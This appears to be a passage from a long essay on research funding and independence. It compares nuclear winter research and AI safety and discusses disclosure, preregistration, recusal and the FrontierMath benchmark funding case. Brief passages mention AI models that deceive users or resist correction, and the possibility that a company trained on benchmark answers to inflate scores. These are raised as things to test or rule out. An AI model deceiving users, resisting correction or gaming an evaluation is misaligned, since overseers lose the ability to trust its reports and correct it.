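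Their model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column and calculated how much sunlight the smoke and dust would absorb at each height and how cold the ground below would become. They found that a war using several thousand megatons could lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. Even 100 megatons on major cities might produce enough smoke to cut direct sunlight by more than 85% and cause months of frost.

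Sagan described these results in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, on October 30, 1983. A large public conference in Washington followed the next day, with support from private foundations. The paper did not appear in *Science* until December 23. That winter Sagan also argued in *Foreign Affairs* for cutting arsenals below the level that could cause the disaster. Within a few months, the same people had produced the finding, publicized it and drawn the policy conclusion. However, they had taken the important precaution of showing the work to a large private meeting of scientists in April 1983 and asking for criticism.

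Critics found a weakness in the nuclear winter model. It treated the atmosphere as a single column, so it had no winds or seasons and could not show how warm oceans heat the land nearby. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling. In 1986 they wrote that the most apocalyptic version of the theory was extremely unlikely, and their result became known as "nuclear autumn". Schneider was also worried about nuclear war, so their criticism was not an attack by the weapons industry. In 1990 Turco, Sagan and their colleagues published a new assessment with less extreme cooling.

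The nuclear winter theory got a test in 1991, when retreating Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. Sagan had warned that the smoke might rise high enough to damage harvests across much of South Asia, but it stayed fairly low and cooled only the surrounding region. This counted against his judgment about oil fires, though smoke from burning cities might behave differently. Later observations favored the theory. After huge forest fires in Canada in 2017, sunlight heated the smoke and lifted it high into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out.

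In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model and found that a war between the United States and Russia could cool the planet by 7 to 8 °C and keep it cold for years, and that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs in a war between India and Pakistan could cool it by more than 1 °C. This confirmation wasn't wholly independent, because Toon and Turco helped write the study of the smaller war, and Georgiy Stenchikov, who worked on both studies, had modeled nuclear winter while working in Moscow in 1983. The climate model was new, but the researchers still had to assume how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere.

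Scientists at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, challenged that assumption in 2018. They simulated the fires themselves and found that most of the smoke from a war between India and Pakistan would stay low, with little effect on the world's climate. Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel. In 2020 researchers at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that the effect on climate depended heavily on how much there was to burn. A weapons laboratory has reason to welcome mild results, while a campaigner against nuclear weapons has reason to welcome severe ones. But their disagreement is now fairly specific, and measurements of cities and fires could help to settle it.

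Egeland and Pelopidas cite historical research showing that NATO officials in the 1980s agreed to stall funding for studies of nuclear winter so as not to draw attention to it. The research continued because scientists could get money from other sources, including the US government. Open Philanthropy later funded work by Robock and Toon. As in AI safety, the donor was worried about the risk it was paying people to study, but in this field scientists with other funders were checking the results.

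### Rivals, experts and tests

| Field | Main funders and their interest | Outside checks | How it fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons policy | Governments and contractors that rely on the weapons; a few foundations that wanted arms control | University scientists, but weak disclosure and no safe test of deterrence | Large and influential, though critics call it conformist |
| Bioethics | Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations, with no product to sell; US government | Doctors, courts and public commissions | Took over much of medical ethics |
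| Molecular nanotechnology | Philanthropists who believed in it | Chemists, most of them hostile | Stayed small, with no working assembler |
| Nuclear winter | Governments, foundations worried about war, later Open Philanthropy | Rival models, weapons laboratories, smoke from real fires | Corrected its early estimates and still disputes the amount of smoke |
| AI safety to 2019 | Open Philanthropy, Tallinn, Musk and others who feared AI, some with shares in AI companies | Few before 2015, more afterwards | Grew fast, with its central forecast untested |

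Nuclear winter research had the best record of correcting its own errors, although its founders campaigned as openly as anyone in AI safety. The most likely reasons are that it had funders with opposing interests, climate scientists who were already experts in the relevant methods, and results that observations could contradict. Four cases are too few to show which of these mattered most, and the fields also differed in other ways, such as how much the public cared about them.

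Having several funders helps only if they disagree about the point in question. Nuclear think tanks often have dozens of donors, but one analyst told Egeland and Pelopidas that all the funders in the analyst's area had broadly the same view. Another said that trying to satisfy several donors at once reduced the work to a bland consensus, though a third thought having many donors gave analysts more freedom. Foreign policy research gained a more useful rival funder when the foundations of the Koch brothers, conservative industrialists who distrusted foreign wars, began to fund security research. The foundations gave about $25 million to university centers between 2015 and 2019. Evangelista recounts that Cornell's peace researchers refused to seek Koch money, while Harvard and MIT accepted it. AI safety had no comparable rival to Open Philanthropy before 2019, since Tallinn and Musk were separate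 donors but shared its fear of AI.

Campos and Schiff point to a different remedy, raising money from many small donors, as the environmental and animal welfare movements did. A field funded this way can survive the loss of any one donor, and its researchers don't have to worry about displeasing a single funder. But small donors can also share a bias, and few could judge a paper on logical uncertainty.

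Established experts are useful even when they are unfriendly. Smalley forced Drexler to explain how an assembler would work, much as Karnofsky forced MIRI to explain why AI would be an agent. But experts also protect their own fields, so chemists' rejection of assemblers doesn't prove that assemblers are impossible. Most computer scientists, the experts closest to MIRI's subject, neither supported its early work nor objected to it.

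The lack of a decisive test is the hardest problem to fix. If nuclear deterrence fails completely, few people may be left to revise the theory, and AI safety has the same problem. However, researchers can test parts of the argument. Scientists used smoke over Kuwait and Canada to test one step in the theory of nuclear winter without a nuclear war, and researchers can test whether existing AI systems deceive their users or resist correction. For most of the period from 2000 to 2019, AI systems were not capable enough for researchers to learn much from such experiments. Now they are, and scientists who have never taken the network's money can run many of them.

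## Rules that protect research independence

Medicine has the best measurements of how sponsors affect research, because companies, governments and charities have all paid for trials of similar treatments. Cochrane's 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* pools 75 papers that grouped drug and medical device studies by funding source. Studies that received money from the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as the others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies were favorable on each measure, 64% of the sponsored studies would find that the product worked and 67% would reach a favorable conclusion.

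Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks, such as random assignment of patients, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. Careless methods therefore don't explain the gap, and a reader who goes through the usual checklist will miss whatever does. A company can, for example, run an impeccable trial that compares its drug with a weak rival. It can also describe modest results generously, and conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies.

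A shift of this size can remove much of a study's value as evidence. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and that independent trials report success for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. A success multiplies the odds that the drug works by 80/20, or 4, and raises the probability from 50% to 80%. Half of all independent trials would succeed, so Cochrane's ratio implies that 63.5% of sponsored trials would. If the extra successes all came from drugs that don't work, sponsored trials would report success for 47% of those drugs instead of 20%. A sponsored success would multiply the odds by only 80/47, or 1.7, and raise the probability to 63%. But if the extra successes came from companies choosing better drugs to test, a sponsored success would be as informative as an independent one.

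These figures apply only partly to donors who fear AI, because a sincere donor has no product to sell. Cochrane also grouped governments and charities together as "non-industry" sponsors, so its review does not measure how much a donor's beliefs matter. Sincere donors and their grantees can still choose convenient questions and overstate results. A careful reader can catch overstatement by comparing the conclusions with the results, but will find it much harder to notice which questions a donor never funded.

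### Disclosure

Disclosure is the most common rule and the easiest to adopt. It is supposed to let people discount advice from someone with a conflict of interest, but in several experiments it left them worse off. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, described the first of these. Volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisors who had seen it more closely. Some advisors earned more when the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to compensate.

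In a later experiment, people chose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Some advisors got a prize only if the person chose the worse lottery. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, report that 52% of people who received bad advice followed it when they didn't know about the conflict of interest, compared with 81% when the advisor disclosed it. People told by the advisor trusted the advice less, but felt that rejecting it would imply the advisor was corrupt. This pressure was much weaker when they learned of the conflict privately from someone else, or could decide out of the advisor's sight.

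Other researchers have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. In one, feedback showed that the advisor had given a number they knew was impossible. In another, the system automatically punished an advisor whenever the person advised asked it to. These conditions seldom hold in practice, because most real bias is unintentional and hard to prove. Cain helped run the original experiments and has a stake in this argument, but the criticism applies well to research on AI risk, since nobody can yet show that an estimate of extinction risk was wrong.

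Disclosure works better when people can refuse the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) showed advisors a grid of 900 dots and told them how many were filled. Their advisees saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for guessing the number of filled dots to within ten. Conflicted advisors earned the most if the guess was at least 100 too high.

| Could the advisor refuse the conflict? | Disclosure | Advisors with a conflict | Average exaggeration | Average pay of the person advised |
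|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100% | 29 dots | $1.37 |
| No | Yes | 100% | 92 dots | $0.65 |
| Yes | No | 63% | 62 dots | $0.71 |
| Yes | Yes | 33% | 8 dots | $1.73 |

The difference in pay in the first two rows could be due to chance, but the difference in exaggeration is too large for that. When advisors could choose whether to have a conflict of interest, the prospect of disclosure made many of them decline it, and most of those gave ethical reasons. This suggests that disclosure is most useful for interests that people can decline, such as shares, consulting fees and seats on a grantee's board. It should do less about old friendships and beliefs, which researchers can't decline.

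Expert readers may also ignore disclosures of funding and conflicts of interest. *Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomized trial at a medical journal with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts. Half of the reviewers saw the authors' full declarations, which made no difference to their recommendations. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don’t Affect Peer Review* (2019) suggests that nobody had told the reviewers how to use the information. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) similarly found that naming a drug trial's funder or its authors' conflicts had no large effect on French family doctors' confidence in the conclusions.

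Open Philanthropy stopped routine public disclosure in 2017, but its grant investigators still tell the people who approve grants about their own ties. The lottery experiment suggests that an approver who hears that a grant would go to a colleague's friend may hesitate to reject it, because a rejection could look like an accusation. This is only a guess, since strangers playing for gift cards are a poor model of a grant committee. But the remedy would be easy, since someone other than the investigator could report the tie and the approvers could vote in private.

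### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Concealment did damage in the case of FrontierMath, a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, announced it in November 2024, with contributions from more than 60 mathematicians. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25% of the problems, while other companies' models had solved less than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support.

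One of Epoch AI's contractors then complained in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many contributors had not known who was paying. OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions. The contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing the problems by email, and most people assumed that no AI company could see the answers. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized and said OpenAI's contract had prevented earlier disclosure.

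The contract only partly explains the secrecy. In a fuller statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI explained that it had needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. But the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and it had told only some of them. Besiroglu also wrote that Epoch AI should have made openness with the mathematicians a condition of the deal. A firm rule against secrecy clauses would have helped, because a small non-profit can more easily refuse one if it refuses them all.

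The secrecy mattered to contributors because of how OpenAI could have used the problems. It could have trained its models on them, which would have made the scores meaningless, and it had promised only verbally not to. Even if it kept that promise, it could have tested many experimental models on the problems and developed whichever did best. Some contributors worried about AI risk and would not have helped a company improve its models this way. One reader of the post thought informing the public about AI's abilities was worth some faster AI development, but the contributors had no chance to make that judgment themselves.

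Later tests did not show that OpenAI had cheated. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported in April 2025 that the released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it, but OpenAI had probably used more computing power in December, and the two tests covered different sets of problems. Problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen provided a stronger check, because a model that had learned the answers to the others should do worse on these. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, on the hardest problems, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back (50%) but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI had access to (18%). The held-back problems may have been easier, but the result is hard to reconcile with memorized answers.

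Disclosure alone could not have produced that evidence. Readers learn from it that OpenAI had a motive and an opportunity to inflate its score, but not whether it did. Holding back problems lets readers check, but it also means fewer outsiders can examine the problems for ordinary mistakes. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. These errors probably distorted scores more than OpenAI's funding did.

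Epoch AI now promises to tell contributors about industry funding and access to data before they start work. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and says that the organization seeks full editorial independence when choosing partners. It also says that Epoch AI invests some of its own money in AI and semiconductor stocks, so that it will have more to spend if AI advances quickly. Epoch AI, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, therefore gains when investors become more optimistic about AI. The holdings are part of a diversified portfolio, and Epoch AI has disclosed them to readers.

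### Recusal and outside review

Recusal means that people with a conflict of interest take no part in the decision. Some institutions go further and separate the people who judge research from those who control the money. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for most public medical research in the country, does both. Outside scientists score each application, and the staff who organize this review do not manage the grants. A reviewer who works at the applicant's university or has recently collaborated with the applicant leaves the room while the others discuss that application.

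Medical journals have weaker safeguards. They usually ask authors and reviewers to declare their interests, but an editor chooses the reviewers and decides what to publish. *Conflict of interest in the peer review process* examined two samples of published studies with open reviews. Between 28% and 30% of the reviewers had made no statement about conflicts, and none of the 31 editors whose names were public had made one. Private foundations have even fewer restrictions. The same program officer can find a researcher, investigate the proposal and recommend the grant, and the foundation can decide whether to consult anyone else.

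Strict recusal excludes the people closest to a piece of research, who also know the most about it. In "Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation" (2017), the economist Danielle Li found that NIH reviewers favored applicants whose work was related to their own, but were also better at telling which of those applicants would do good research. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so excluding reviewers with related work could have made the NIH's choices worse.

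Li's study supports Karnofsky's argument that a funder should listen to people in its own circle. But she studied intellectual closeness, not friendship or marriage, and there is no reason to think that living with an applicant adds as much to a reviewer's expertise. The reviewers she studied also sat on panels with other scientists who could disagree with them. A funder could keep most of the benefit by letting an expert with a conflict of interest explain what they know and then leave before the vote.

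In AI safety, FLI's 2015 competition followed the NIH model most closely. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI followed it only in part, because outsiders did not judge the work's relevance. Outside review would have helped least in the field's first decade, when most academics had no interest in the subject.

### Registering studies in advance

Researchers register a study by publishing what they will measure and how they will analyze it before they collect data. Registration prevents them from choosing their question after seeing the results. This matters because, by the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 5% chance of appearing to affect any one outcome. If researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

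Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large drug and supplement trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, after researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 (8%) did. Twelve of those 25 trials found a benefit on some other heart-related measure, which some researchers might have presented as the main result without registration.

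Registration may not explain all of the fall in positive results. Heart treatment had improved by 2000, so new drugs had less room to do better. But Kaplan and Irvin found no change in how often trials used a placebo, and a drug company's involvement made no difference to the chance of a positive result. The trials were also publicly funded, so they show that researchers can fool themselves without a commercial sponsor, which makes them more relevant to AI safety than Cochrane's ratios.

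Registration works only if somebody compares the plan with the published paper. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals. They found that 58 left out planned outcomes or added new ones without disclosure, even though the journals had endorsed rules against this.

AI safety researchers can easily register surveys and experiments on existing models. A team that studies whether models deceive their users, for example, can define deception before it reads the transcripts, which would answer the complaint that such researchers see what they expect to see. Registration is much less useful for MIRI's early mathematics or Bostrom's philosophical arguments, because neither involved collecting data. It would also slow exploratory work, in which researchers don't yet know what to look for, but they can explore first and then register a second study to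 confirm what they found.

### Refusing money and finding other donors

Some organizations avoid a conflict of interest by refusing payment from the companies whose models they test. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it does use free computing credits and model access from them. A company therefore can't threaten METR's salaries, but it can make METR's work harder by withholding a model.

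According to a participant in a 2024 forum debate, METR and the research group it grew out of, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), also mostly tried to avoid money from Open Philanthropy. Paul Christiano had founded ARC, and personal ties between its staff and Open Philanthropy's created a conflict of interest. The participant argued that this caution unfortunately made everyone else more dependent on Open Philanthropy, because METR and ARC took up a very large part of the money from other donors.

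When an evaluator refuses a large donor's money and raises funds from other donors instead, it becomes more independent but leaves other organizations slightly more dependent on the large donor. Suppose one donor gives $100 million a year and all the others together give $20 million, so the large donor provides 83% of the total. If the evaluator raises $10 million from the other donors, the remaining organizations have $110 million to share, and 91% of it comes from the large donor.

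This harm does not arise if the organization attracts donors who would not otherwise have funded AI safety. METR partly did this in 2024, when it raised about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists that mostly supports other causes. A field may also reasonably accept some concentration elsewhere to keep its evaluators independent, because governments and companies rely on their findings more than on most research.

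Nobody publishes complete accounts for the field, so its current funding shares are uncertain. Coefficient Giving spent more than $205 million on groups working on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025, or roughly $110 million a year. The forum participant put the field's total spending at about $400 million a year and named AI companies as the other main source. On those figures, Coefficient Giving provides a little over a quarter of the money, and most of the rest probably comes from AI companies, which have an obvious interest in the results.

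Coefficient Giving's share is far larger at some independent groups. Epoch AI lists every donation of $70,000 or more that it has received since 2022:

| Donor | Total to October 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47.8 million | 96% |
| Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.2 million | 2% |
| Five others | $1.0 million | 2% |

The table leaves out Epoch AI's income from contracts and a Schmidt Sciences grant whose size Epoch AI doesn't give. Even so, the list of nine donors makes Epoch AI's funding look more varied than it is. Economists who study monopolies correct for unequal shares by squaring each share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. Ten equal donors would score 10. Epoch AI's donors score 1.1, barely more than the score of 1 they would get if Coefficient Giving were the only donor. Coefficient Giving's $22.7 million grant in October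 2026 made up almost half of the listed total.

Separate panels can give one donor's funding some of the variety that several donors would provide. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several advisers to rate applications independently, and a project can win support because one of them is enthusiastic, even if the others are not. This protects unusual work that a cautious committee might reject. But most of the money still comes from Tallinn, so an applicant who wanted to show that the risk from AI was small might not find an enthusiastic adviser on any panel.

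Governments are the most plausible source of money from outside the network. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and funds alignment research, and public research councils can use the same review system for AI safety as for physics. But public money has its own bias. In February 2025, British ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

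### Adversarial collaboration and paid criticism

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree in advance which results would support each side. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed the method and applied it to his own 2010 finding that people's daily happiness stopped rising once they earned about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth had later found that happiness kept rising past that income. In 2023 the two published a joint analysis with Barbara Mellers, who acted as mediator. They found that happiness leveled off only among the least happy people and kept rising with income for most others.

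The method succeeded there because both sides accepted the same data, which already contained the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants had no such data on human extinction, and months of debate left their estimates almost unchanged. For AI risk, an adversarial collaboration is more likely to settle smaller questions, such as whether a model that behaved deceptively in one laboratory does so again under conditions a skeptic chose. Enough such answers could eventually shift opinions about the larger question.

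People who believe AI is dangerous can make a career of studying the arguments, but those who doubt it have little reason to spend a year on them. Paying critics can correct this imbalance. But a funder that hires its own critics still chooses who they are and what they examine, and a critic who hopes for a second grant may become gentler. An independent panel could instead choose the critics and pay them with money that the funder had committed in advance and could not withdraw.

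### The 2026 proposal for alignment research

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, combines several of these rules in one code. Its eight principles include registering studies, reporting failures and negative results, disclosing funders and conflicts of interest, and having an independent team try to disprove any major safety claim. The demands increase with the stakes. Early speculation needs little more than clear labels and a statement of conflicts, while a claim that a company uses to justify releasing a model would have to meet the whole code.

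Navaie would require authors to disclose any access that outsiders would lack when trying to repeat the work, such as access to private models or test answers. This requirement is directly relevant to FrontierMath. Where openness could be dangerous, a named committee would decide what to withhold, publish its reasons and set a date to reconsider. Navaie also proposes random audits and a lottery to decide which important claims get independent checks, so that researchers could not steer auditors toward their strongest work.

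Navaie's evidence that the field needs such a code is preliminary. He examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. If a quarter of all alignment papers had such checks, a random sample of ten would include none of those papers about 6% of the time, so the checks are probably uncommon. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations seriously, however. Navaie coded all ten papers himself, and a larger study with a second coder is under way.

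He also scored eight influential papers against the code, and all four groups of papers got zero for full reporting and disclosure. A second person scored three of the papers and mostly agreed with him. However, one of the paper's central claims, that independent verification scored near zero in every group, is contradicted by its own table, which gives three of the four groups at least 0.75 out of 2. Those scores are still low, and under the code a team can score 1 just by checking its own work thoroughly.

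Researchers who followed the code would spend time on documentation, and a company that adopted it alone could fall behind competitors that didn't. Navaie therefore wants conferences, funders and regulators to require it. He suggests that funders reserve 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims. At Coefficient Giving's recent rate of spending, that would be roughly $5 million to $11 million a year, compared with the $225,000 in essay prizes that Open Philanthropy awarded in 2023.

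Small groups might struggle to comply with the code, which would strengthen the large organizations that already have staff, computing power and access to models. Navaie would offset this with shared testing tools, free computing time and grants for replication. Nobody has tried the code, so its effect on the reliability of research is unknown. He proposes a trial comparing projects that follow it with projects that don't. Even if the code works, it would govern how researchers report their studies, not whom donors fund, so it could not remove the selection effect.

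### Too few qualified people

The main objection to strict rules is that they would have deprived the field of reviewers and money when it was small. Most people qualified to judge the work were friends or colleagues of those doing it, and most of the money came from advocates. Li's results strengthen this objection because they suggest that even a large field with thousands of possible reviewers can lose by excluding those who know an applicant's work.

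The objection applies to some rules much more than others. Recusal and outside review require more qualified people, but a group can publish a list of its ties, write down a prediction before an experiment, and have an accountant check its books without them. The Singularity Institute could have done all three in 2005. Refusing money was unrealistic for such a poor group, but it is a real option for an established evaluator with several possible donors.

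Rules can also become stricter as a field grows, much as Navaie demands more when the stakes are higher. The size of a grant is a reasonable trigger for stricter rules. Spending $100,000 on outside advice before giving OpenAI $30 million in 2017 would have added 0.3% to Open Philanthropy's cost. Not all the advisers would have needed to understand AI alignment, since someone with long experience of company boards could have judged what one seat was worth.
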